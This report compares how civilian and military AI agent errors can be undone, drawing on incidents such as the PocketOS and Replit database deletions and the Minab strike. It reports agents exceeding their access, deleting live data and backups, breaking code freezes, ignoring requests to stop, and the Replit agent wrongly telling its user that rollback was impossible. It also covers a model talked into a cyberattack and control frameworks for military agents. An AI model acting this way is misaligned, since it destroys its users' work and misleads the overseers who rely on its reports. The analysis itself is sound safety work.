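# Reversibility and recovery time: how civilian and military AI agent errors differ

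## What it means to undo an agent's error

Reversibility is the degree to which an action's effect can be undone, and recovery time is how long undoing it takes. Both matter for AI agents, which now run commands and change records in companies and armed forces. *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* (Computing) reports that in April 2026 an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, with a single command to the cloud provider Railway. A 30-hour outage followed, and Railway later restored the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026). On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026),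 which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to American media reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), but they could not reverse the deaths.

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, changing data or sending messages. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) limits the term to systems whose steps have observable side effects, which excludes a chatbot that only answers. An agent carried out the PocketOS deletion, but people chose the target in the Minab strike, with help from the Maven Smart System. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to act on. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does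 It Do?* describes a workflow in which a user picks a target that a computer-vision model has found and compares the weapons in reach. Public evidence on errors by military language-model agents is thin, so this report uses the strike as an analogy for the harm such an error could cause.

Restoration returns the affected thing to its earlier state, as when an engineer rebuilds a database from a backup. Compensation makes up for an effect without removing it, as a refund does. The idea of compensation comes from database theory. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed breaking long jobs into steps and pairing each step with another that offsets it, and Zhai and colleagues apply this idea to agents. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore what it affected or adequately compensate for its effect. Whether compensation is adequate is a judgement, and much of the disagreement about particular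 actions is about who makes that judgement.

Detection time runs from the error until someone notices it. Restore time runs from then until the earlier state is back, and the two together make up recovery time. Residue is the harm that remains after recovery, such as the bookings a rental firm lost while its records were down. The point of no return, which comes before these periods begin, is the moment after which nobody can stop or recall the action. For an email, that is the click on "send", or some seconds later if the mail program holds messages back. For a missile, it depends on whether the crew can divert it in flight.

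Planning theory, the branch of AI that studies how to chain actions towards a goal, has a stricter test. An action *a* is reversible if some sequence of actions π, carried out after *a*, brings back the initial state *s*, so that π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work that treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Whether an action is reversible also depends on what counts as part of the state. Zhai and colleagues divide the state into what the agent knows and the state of the world. A program can always roll back what the agent knows by cutting the agent's context, but it can only partly roll back the world. They argue that once an action has changed the world in a way that has no exact inverse, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for the change. Their proof follows directly from how they define the classes of actions, so its conclusions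 apply to a particular action only if that action has been classified correctly, and a more capable agent might find a remedy that nobody had listed. Even so, a better planner would make fewer errors but could not unsend a message that had already been sent.

### Five classes and three conditions

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five. The extra class covers actions that can be reversed only with another person's help or with effort that nobody can bound in advance. It matters for military work because much of what an agent might touch is physical or belongs to another unit. The criteria and default rules below come from Waghmare and Sufi, and the examples are illustrative.

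| Class | Criterion | Default rule for the agent | Everyday example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act alone | Looking up a delivery date | Searching an archive of satellite images |
| R1, restorable | The actor holds a record of the prior state and can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing a private file that has a saved version | Editing an unsent draft of an after-action report |
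| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget | Booking the wrong train on a ticket with a cancellation fee | Ordering the wrong spare parts from a supplier that takes returns |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | Locking a colleague out of an account | Sending a supply convoy to the wrong depot |
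| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate the consequence | Never act alone | Emailing a customer list to a stranger | Launching a strike, or sending a unit's position to the wrong recipient |

An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and a tool counts as R4 until someone describes it in the scheme. The agent may take an R4 action only if a person authorises it.

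In Waghmare and Sufi's account, exact restoration, which characterizes R1, has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, through either a version history or a copy made before the action. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's intervention. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS case did not meet the second requirement. The company had lost its own backups, and its provider, Railway, at first appeared unable to recover anything. Railway did restore the data, but PocketOS could not have done so itself, so the error is R3 at best under the five classes. An agent can also misjudge whether its error is reversible. In the Replit deletion of July 2025, the agent told its user that restoration was impossible, but saved checkpoints later reversed the damage, according to IT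 Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026).

A strike fails the second requirement even when the records are complete. Engineers with full plans of a building can rebuild it in a year or two, given money and labour, but no record can bring back a person who has been killed. A strike also fails the third requirement, because survivors, neighbours and governments have seen it and begun to respond. The sender of a message keeps a copy and may even have the right to delete the message from the server, so a sent message fails only the third requirement, because someone has read it.

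When an agent exposes a planned operation, the plan itself doesn't change, but an opponent now knows it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a US Defense Department trial of AI for classifying and handling sensitive information, where this kind of error could happen. If an agent marked a secret document as releasable, an official could correct the label in seconds and the correction would reach every copy, but anyone who had already read the document would still know what it said. A commander can limit the harm by canceling or rescheduling the operation, but the opponent has still learned how the commander plans.

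Not everyone would put a sent message in R4. Zhai and colleagues list it as compensable, with a follow-up correction as the remedy, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) likewise pairs an erroneous notification with a cancellation message. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the outcome is acceptable to the user, and an email with the wrong meeting time meets that test once a correction follows. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether outsiders have received the content, so they keep a sent message in R4 even where the sender can delete the stored copy. Their stricter reading fits military messages better, since the reader who matters most may be an adversary who will still know the original content after a correction, but it overstates the problem for most office email.

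Civilian work is not all R1 either. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call, including those of the code-hosting service GitHub and the payment company Stripe. Of these, 333 are labelled R0. The other 203 change something, and 115 of them, or 57 per cent, are labelled R4. These figures are uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and classified 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might be watching and who could carry out the recovery, which are the second and third requirements. The classes therefore provide a common vocabulary but not yet a reliable measurement. Even so, the draft labels make it implausible that civilian errors are mild because civilian tools are inherently reversible.

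### Severity is a separate question

Reversibility describes whether someone can put an effect right, and severity describes how bad the effect is. Waghmare and Sufi warn against using reversibility as a stand-in for severity, because a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives. If an agent halves a month's pay for ten thousand soldiers, back pay with interest can compensate them, but some of their families will already have missed their rent. Conversely, an email that misspells a colleague's name and a practice round fired on a range can't be undone, but neither is important.

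Real incidents also show that an error's reversibility does not determine how much harm it does. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) describes how Kiro, an Amazon agent, reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. The service was recoverable, but the interruption was still costly. In another case, a programmer rejected an agent's code change, and the agent published essays accusing the programmer of prejudice against AIs. Publication is R4 under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, but the only reported damage was an unpleasant episode for one person. A gate based only on reversibility would stop the misspelt email and, given a large enough pre-approved budget, let the payroll error through.

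### A simple model of loss

Time and residue fit into one line. The formula is this reference's own, a device for keeping the terms apart and not an empirical finding:

loss per error = harm per hour × (detection time + restore time) + residue

The first term grows for as long as the error stands. The second is whatever remains after recovery. An irreversible action needs a convention, because its earlier state never comes back and its restore time would otherwise be infinite. Under this convention, restore time ends when responders have put right everything they can (the wounded are in hospital, the false target is off the list), and everything else counts as residue.

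The next table uses invented numbers in arbitrary units of harm. Both errors have the same hourly harm and recovery time, so only the residue differs.

| | Deleted database | Wrong strike |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per hour | 10 | 10 |
| Detection time | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Restore time | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| Residue | 20 | 10,000 |
| Loss | 10 × 30 + 20 = 320 | 10 × 30 + 10,000 = 10,300 |
| Loss if recovery takes 3 hours in all | 10 × 3 + 20 = 50 | 10 × 3 + 10,000 = 10,030 |
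| Reduction | 84% | 2.6% |

Cutting recovery from thirty hours to three saves 270 units in both columns, which is most of the database loss but a small fraction of the strike loss. Faster recovery can remove at most *hT* / (*hT* + *R*) of a loss, where *h* is harm per hour, *T* is recovery time and *R* is residue. This share is 94 per cent for the database and 3 per cent for the strike. The contrast holds even if the strike's hourly harm is ten times higher because the wounded lie untreated. The strike loss is then 13,000 units, and the same improvement in recovery removes about a fifth of it.

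Suppose a developer can either halve the number of errors or cut recovery time to three hours. For each database error that would otherwise have occurred, halving the error rate saves 160 units on average and faster recovery saves 270, so the developer should buy backups. For each wrong strike, halving the error rate saves 5,150 units, while faster recovery still saves 270. A company with good rollback can reasonably tolerate an agent that errs fairly often, but the same tolerance would be reckless in a targeting cell, even if the agent erred no more often there.

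The formula is a simplification. Harm per hour is seldom constant; an outage does a shop little harm at four in the morning. Recovery time can also affect residue. After the PocketOS deletion, Tom's Hardware reported, Railway broadened a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Under a rule of that kind, an error noticed in hour 47 causes a day's trouble, while one noticed two hours later may mean losing the database. Restoration can add residue, as in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, where putting back an old copy of a file wiped out a colleague's later edits. The formula also counts one error at a time. Quick detection does almost nothing for the victims of a first wrong strike, but it may prevent a second if the fault lies in a shared target list. This benefit counts toward the error rate, not recovery.

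### What militaries ask agents to do

Most military agents that the public knows about handle paperwork. Breaking Defense reported that US defence personnel built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks in the spring of 2026, using a Google tool on the department's unclassified system. Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports or estimate what an operation would require. A person is meant to review each draft before it goes anywhere, which keeps the agent's own step in R1. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes others that turn images into memos or analyse financial data. In August, the business software company Salesforce announced that the Army's Human Resources Command had approved its agents for work with sensitive information (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*). Errors in this work would look much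 like errors in any large company.

Network defence sits higher on the scale. Army Cyber Command trained agents in a closed test environment, then let them into the Army's part of the defence network, with human operators checking their work. Its commander, Christopher Eubank, told an Army conference that no agent had yet strayed, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), which also reports a plan to loosen the limits as the agents learn. An agent that cut off a unit's access would be taking an R3 action, because access is among the things Waghmare and Sufi assign to R3 by rule.

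Targeting errors are among the hardest to undo. The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) called for agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The resulting programme, Agent Network, scans intelligence and operational systems and presents commanders with options within seconds. It does not select or strike targets on its own, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Errors may still be slow to detect. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

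Proposing a target is R0 under the five classes, because the agent reads data and shows a list without changing anything in the world. If a commander orders a strike based on a wrong entry in that list, the strike is R4. A scheme that rates each tool call by its own effects records only the R0 proposal.

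## Four views of what civilian errors say about military use

In the spring of 2026, an AI error nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the account that four anonymous sources gave CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and it wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and halted the operation.

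The chatbot only answered questions, so the case is an analogy for an agent's error, not an example. The case ended before anyone boarded, and the best-known civilian agent errors also ended with little lasting damage. Writers on AI and war draw quite different conclusions from such outcomes. Their reasons fit into four arguments, and a person can accept more than one.

### Recovery explains the harmlessness

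1. In the best-known civilian cases, agents did serious damage and people then undid most of it.
2. The undoing kept the final harm small. The errors themselves were not mild.
3. Nobody can undo a lethal strike.
4. Agents in military use will also make serious errors, and not so rarely that the difference in harm per error stops mattering.
5. Therefore anyone who judges military risk by the small final harm in civilian cases will judge it too low.

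No single author makes this whole argument. The first premise rests on cases such as PocketOS and Replit. For the second, Vanlightly writes in *Remediation*, a blog post about two coding agents that deleted users' data, that people can often reverse an agent's action only if somebody set up the means beforehand. For the third, the law professor Rebecca Crootof writes of the Minab strike in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that "Americans cannot undo what was done in our name". She adds that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental civilian harm, so the victims cannot count on compensation either. But Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets more than the software, so her article only partly supports the fourth premise.

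Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), comes closest to a general theory. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do after it fails and before a human operator can correct it. Damage potential rises with the hazard of the task and the time until correction. His main military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. He credits the operators with halting the system before the two incidents grew into mass fratricide, but they could do no more than halt it. Damage potential therefore covers stopping an error, and Scharre says much less about undoing one. For a database, the gap between stopping an error and undoing it is often small, because engineers stop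 the agent and then restore the data.

Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) explicitly connects civilian errors to military ones. It begins with a safety researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her inbox and ignored her requests to stop, then turns to the Patriot shootdowns. Scharre does not mention whether the researcher got her emails back, although the argument from recovery depends on this. He does note that after the second shootdown, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion, a lasting effect that is easy to overlook.

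The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, since human approval might make military errors much rarer. With the invented figures used earlier, strikes would have to go wrong about 32 times less often than database work for the two to do equal total harm. The Patriot's record is ambiguous. The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements in the invasion, with a human in the loop both times. But Scharre also cites a Defense Science Board estimate that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per encounter tiny.

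### The line runs between kinds of action

1. Whether people can undo an error depends on the action and its circumstances, as the three requirements for exact restoration show.
2. Much military work consists of actions that people can redo, such as drafting reports and ordering parts.
3. Much civilian work includes actions that nobody can take back, such as sending or publishing information.
4. Therefore the sector in which an agent works is a poor guide to how reversible its errors are, and the useful comparison is between similar actions in either sector.

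Waghmare and Sufi supply the first and third premises, though their registry covers civilian tools. The second follows from what militaries plan to automate. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that agents will be used in everything from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, describes a battlefield system in which an agent might collect more sensor data or reposition itself without asking, but a person would have to authorise a strike that risks irreversible harm.

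There is some evidence that sorting actions this way is more useful than only separating reading from writing. Waghmare and Sufi applied a guard built on their classes to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The guard held that action for approval in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based only on reading and writing held it in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. However, 29 is a small number, and none of the runs was military.

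Civilian automation can also kill, which gives the third premise a different kind of support. Scharre describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots misread what the aircraft was doing. All 228 people on board died. No AI agent was involved, so the case is only an analogy, but no backup could have reversed the deaths.

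This argument remains strong for the Army's personnel office but is weak for an intelligence cell, because actions form chains, as when a target proposal leads to a strike. Oktenli warns that a control which checks steps one at a time will miss the harm. The false report about the Chinese ship was staff work, which the second premise treats as easy to redo. An official could have corrected the text in minutes, but the aircraft would still have been in the air. A defender could reply that each task should be classed by the worst action other people may take based on its output. That is sensible, but it moves most intelligence reporting into R4. Since intelligence that feeds weapons is found mainly in armed forces, the line between kinds of action then falls much closer to the line between sectors.

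### Recoverability is a design choice

1. People could undo civilian errors because someone had earlier built in backups, saved versions or delays.
2. Armed forces can build equivalents, such as a pause before consequential actions, automatic limits on a failing agent and a way to withdraw false information.
3. These devices can take effect before the point of no return.
4. Therefore much of the irreversibility of military errors comes from how people design the systems, and armed forces can reduce it.

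*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) offers the fullest proposal, a governance framework for military agents. The framework tracks six measures of how well a commander controls a group of agents, including how far the agents' beliefs have drifted from the commander's and how much of their allowance for irreversible actions they have used. The overall score is the lowest of the six. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they may not act on their own.

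Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. At minute 23 an adversary feeds in false sensor data, and three drones infer that a valuable target is nearby. The commander tells them to disregard it, but one drone only partly obeys, and at minute 28 the score drops far enough to trigger the limit. That drone's beliefs are then reset, and by minute 45 everything is back to normal.

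However, the drones in the scenario only observe. The commander restores their picture of the world and control over them, both of which are information. In the five minutes between the false data and the restriction, the agents were monitored more closely but could still take irreversible actions within their allowance. If one had been armed and authorised to fire, the reset would have come too late to protect anyone at the crossing.

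Nextgov's *When AI agents go rogue, the federal government needs reversible resilience* applies the same idea to government offices. Its author, Travis Rosiek, wants agencies to be able to roll back individual agent actions within minutes and to keep any system they cannot reverse away from sensitive work. Rosiek is the public-sector technology chief of Rubrik, a data-resilience company, so he has a commercial interest in agencies following this advice. He proposes to roll back only data and software: files, databases, configurations and code repositories. Applied literally to targeting, his rule against using irreversible systems for sensitive work would exclude agents altogether.

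Military history offers better support. In the CNAS article, Scharre contrasts two cyber weapons. Stuxnet, which targeted Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries by 2010, but safeguards in its design prevented collateral damage. The Russian NotPetya worm of 2017 had no such safeguards, spread beyond its Ukrainian targets and caused $10 billion in damage. Two weapons are a small sample, and their makers may have cared about bystanders to different degrees, but they still show that designers can limit the harm a weapon does when it spreads beyond its targets.

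Armies have also redesigned weapons after errors. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton describes how the US Army changed its rules for the Patriot after 2003 so that crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode. They typically still use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, because having a person decide each shot would slow the defence down. Designers have less freedom when there is less time to decide.

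The second premise is weak in its use of "equivalents", because a backup helps after an error and a pause helps only before one. In the loss formula, a pause or a manual mode reduces the number of wrong strikes but not the residue of each one. Withdrawing false information is closer to true restoration, but it is difficult. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) breaks it into deciding which version of a fact is still valid, getting the correction to every plan that depends on it while there is time to act, and re-establishing a working baseline without throwing away everything else. The design argument therefore holds well for military information and for actions still under way, but its first premise has no military counterpart for completed strikes.

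### Other differences matter more

1. Total harm depends on how often errors happen and how soon someone notices them, as well as on whether anyone can undo them.
2. In war, an opponent tries to cause errors.
3. Fewer outsiders can see military errors and force a correction.
4. AI systems make unfamiliar kinds of error, which people's existing checks are likely to miss.
5. Opponents, secrecy and unfamiliar errors would remain even if armed forces could undo every action.
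6. Therefore recoverability accounts for only part of the gap between civilian and military risk, and perhaps not the largest part.

The main advocate is Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point who writes in a personal capacity. His *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) responds to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and mistakes are expensive. Sullivan notes that they make an exception for military AI, which they say has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". That exception only limits the scope of their argument. Sullivan himself argues that military AI is riskier, because of incentives and secrecy. A company that deploys a bad tool faces lawsuits and loses customers, whereas the harm from a bad military tool falls on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians. Under the Pentagon's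 AI strategy, the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

Sullivan's examples show how civilian errors come to light. When a chatbot invents legal citations, the judge notices, and when a hiring tool discriminates, the applicants sue. In war the facts on the ground are often unclear, and classification keeps outsiders from the data they would need to identify errors. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, a piece critical of military AI, reports that when people pressed the United States about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that led to civilian deaths, the department replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that if the system that recommended an action also supplies the data about its effects, commanders may infer success without observing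 it and carry the error into the next decision.

The ship incident partly fits this pattern. Internal checks worked, since officials inside the chain caught the mistake in time. But the false report had circulated that spring, and the public learned of it only in September, from anonymous sources.

Military agents face more opponents than civilian ones, but the difference is one of degree. Scharre observes that everyone who runs a nuclear power plant wants it to work safely, while a military system has enemies who will hack it, feed it false data or exploit patterns in its behaviour. Civilian agents have opponents too. Oktenli opens with a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group presented the operation to a commercial model as an authorised exercise and used the model against about thirty organisations.

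The evidence is most mixed for the view that AI makes unfamiliar errors. Crootof recounts a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. No human sentry would have let them by. However, she also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification, a mistake humans have long made, caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. AI may mainly make that mistake harder to spot. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who says that bad analysts always neglected to ask where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

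The fifth premise needs a correction. Secrecy and unfamiliar errors both delay detection, and nobody can start to undo an error until someone notices it, so much of this argument is about the first stage of recovery. Military feedback can also improve or worsen depending on what governments do. British and American investigators examined the Patriot shootdowns in detail, and Crootof describes how the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm before the current leadership eliminated the positions.

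### The facts on which the views part

Five factual questions separate these arguments.

1. How often did people undo civilian agents' errors? If the famous recoveries are typical, the argument from recovery has its starting point. If many errors stayed uncorrected, civilian use was never as harmless as it looked, and the case for comparing actions instead of sectors gets stronger.

2. What made the undoing possible? Deliberate preparation would favour the design argument, because armed forces can prepare too. If recovery worked mainly because data is cheap to copy, the lesson will not reach much beyond data. Research on agents offers little sign that the ability comes from the agents themselves. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any rollback mechanism, and that even fewer could reverse an outside effect such as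 a payment.

3. Which military errors can nobody undo, and how much of the agents' work can lead to them? If such errors arise only where an agent controls a weapon, a short list of forbidden actions might be enough. If ordinary reports and summaries can also set them off, the list has to cover much of a headquarters.

4. Can a military unit tolerate hours of recovery? PocketOS survived a 30-hour outage. An air-defence unit without its target data for 30 hours might not, even if it got back every record. Scharre notes that regulators can halt trading on a stock market that goes wrong, but that war has no arbiter to call "time out". The more an opponent can do during the outage, the less a successful restoration is worth.

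5. Can engineers build recall into military systems? Officials were able to stop the boarding of the Chinese ship because hours or minutes remained between launching the aircraft and reaching the deck. A faster weapon leaves a shorter gap, and a recall signal is also something an enemy can jam or forge.

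## How civilian agent errors were undone, and how often they were not

The belief that people undo most civilian agent errors rests largely on four incidents in which the owners recovered what an agent had deleted. Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the matter. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) collects the daily posts of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out Replit's coding agent. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is a timeline by Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who teaches online courses at DataTalks.Club and published it as alexeyondata. For the third incident, PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for the cloud provider Railway. Accounts of the fourth incident,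 at Amazon's cloud division AWS, conflict. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

Errors that nobody undid get less coverage, but two research collections fill some of the gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies reported incidents, and *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) grades public reports of undo functions and other recovery tools in real use. The table lists four of their cases alongside the four recoveries.

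| Incident | What was lost | What restored it | Who held the means | Recovery time | Residue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The platform's rollback function | The user | About a day | Little reported | The Register |
| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | One running service in one region | Presumably a rebuild | Amazon | About 13 hours | None reported | The Decoder |
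| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | 2.5 years of coursework and the automated backups | A snapshot the customer could not see | AWS support | About 23 hours | Higher cloud bill | alexeyondata |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and the customer's backups | An old backup, then the provider's own copy | Railway | About three days | Lost trading, manual rebuilding of bookings | Crane |
| Google Antigravity | A whole drive partition | Nothing; attempts largely failed | Nobody | No recovery | Most of the files | Wang and colleagues |
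| Gemini CLI | Files in a user's home folders | No full restoration reported | Nobody known | No recovery reported | Lost files | Hapuarachchi |
| Gmail inbox | More than 200 emails | Nothing | Nobody | No recovery | The emails | Wang and colleagues |
| Booking waitlist | A stranger's place in the queue | Nothing the agent could do | Perhaps the venue | No recovery reported | The lost place | Wang and colleagues |

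### Copies beyond the agent's reach

An agent that works with its owner's credentials can delete whatever the owner can delete, usually including the owner's backups. This happened at DataTalks.Club. Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" listing what exists. He had moved to a new laptop and left the file behind, so Terraform treated the existing site as absent and began building everything again. He noticed, stopped the agent and asked it to delete the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old file across. The agent loaded that file and ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed in it, which included the real database. This also deleted the automated snapshots, copies of the database that AWS had made each night.

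Grigorev opened a support ticket and paid for faster service. About ninety minutes after the deletion, AWS staff found a snapshot that he had not known about and that his console did not show. Fortune (2026) also reported that AWS support helped him recover the data. He writes that he had never fully tested whether his backups could be restored. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme the error was therefore R3, like the one at PocketOS.

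PocketOS recovered in the same way, though early reports said that data had been lost. Before anyone at Railway had confirmed that a recovery was possible, Crane wrote that the deletion destroyed every backup on the disk and that the newest usable copy was three months old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the same early stage and records "significant data loss". Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. These accounts can both be true because Railway keeps two kinds of backup. The backups that customers set up were on the same virtual disk as the data, so deleting the disk also removed them from the customer's view. Railway also stores "disaster backups" at another site, in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not the customer has set up any of their own.

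Railway's extra copies protect against only some errors. Some weeks later, another customer, docrocket-mad, reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a command had wiped the tables of a children's science education business about twenty minutes earlier, and asked for the help PocketOS had received. A reply on the support forum explained that Railway could not provide it. Railway's safeguards cover the loss of a whole disk, but here the disk was intact and the database had run a valid command, which Railway could not reverse without the customer's own backups. The customer had saved a copy of the raw files and was trying to reconstruct the data from the database's log. Nothing in the thread indicates that an AI agent issued the command, so the case is only a comparison. An agent could easily issue the same command, though, and the error would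 affect less of the system than the PocketOS deletion did but be harder to undo.

Lemkin, by contrast, could recover the data himself, because the rollback that Replit's agent had said was impossible worked when he tried it. According to a description of the feature quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers "any database changes". Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge a claim like the agent's instead of relying on it. A user who believed the agent might have started over and made the loss permanent.

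In the 13-hour Amazon outage linked to Kiro, by contrast, no one reported lost data. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let the agent make the changes itself in mid-December 2025. Amazon blames a misconfigured role that gave the tool broader access than it should have had, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which displays customers' AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and did not affect storage or databases. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the outage, GeekWire reports, and denies the Financial Times's claim of a second event. Reuters carried both the newspaper's account and Amazon's.

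These versions conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues report that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the rule that two people must approve a production change. The access controls were misconfigured, but Kiro also chose badly when it deleted an environment to fix a bug. For recovery, it mattered more that Amazon owned the agent, the service and the machines, so it needed no outside help. A service of this sort can also usually be rebuilt from its configuration. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

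### Recovery time and residue

People noticed the database deletions quickly, because a missing database takes its website down. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Grigorev saw that the course platform was down soon after the command finished. People therefore spent nearly all the recovery time restoring the data, and most of that went to finding out whether a copy existed and getting hold of it. AWS staff confirmed that a snapshot existed at about half past midnight, but Grigorev did not have his database back until around ten the next evening.

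The 30 hours that many reports give for PocketOS understates its recovery time. When Crane wrote the post, on a Saturday, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway could not yet say whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS was running again on the three-month-old backup, with large gaps. Euronews reports that Crane confirmed the recovery of the lost data on Monday, which it counts as two days after the incident, but Crane's post places the deletion on Friday afternoon. The outage may have lasted about 30 hours or less, while recovering the lost data took about three days.

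Those days had lasting effects. On the Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Stripe, the payment system, continued to bill newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to fix. The estimate predates Railway's recovery of the data, which probably shortened the work, although someone presumably also had to merge the recovered data with what the firms had entered in the meantime.

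DataTalks.Club suffered less harm, with a day offline and a support plan that adds about 10 per cent to its cloud bill. One table in the restored database held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had begun planning how to rescue the course in progress, but he writes that older courses would have been lost permanently. He has since set up a program that rebuilds the database from its backup every night and runs a query on the result to check that the backup works.

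Lemkin got his data back, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025). Masad announced automatic separation of test and live databases as well. The fault remained, however. On 20 July, a day after Lemkin reported the successful rollback, he ordered another freeze on code changes and the agent broke it within seconds.

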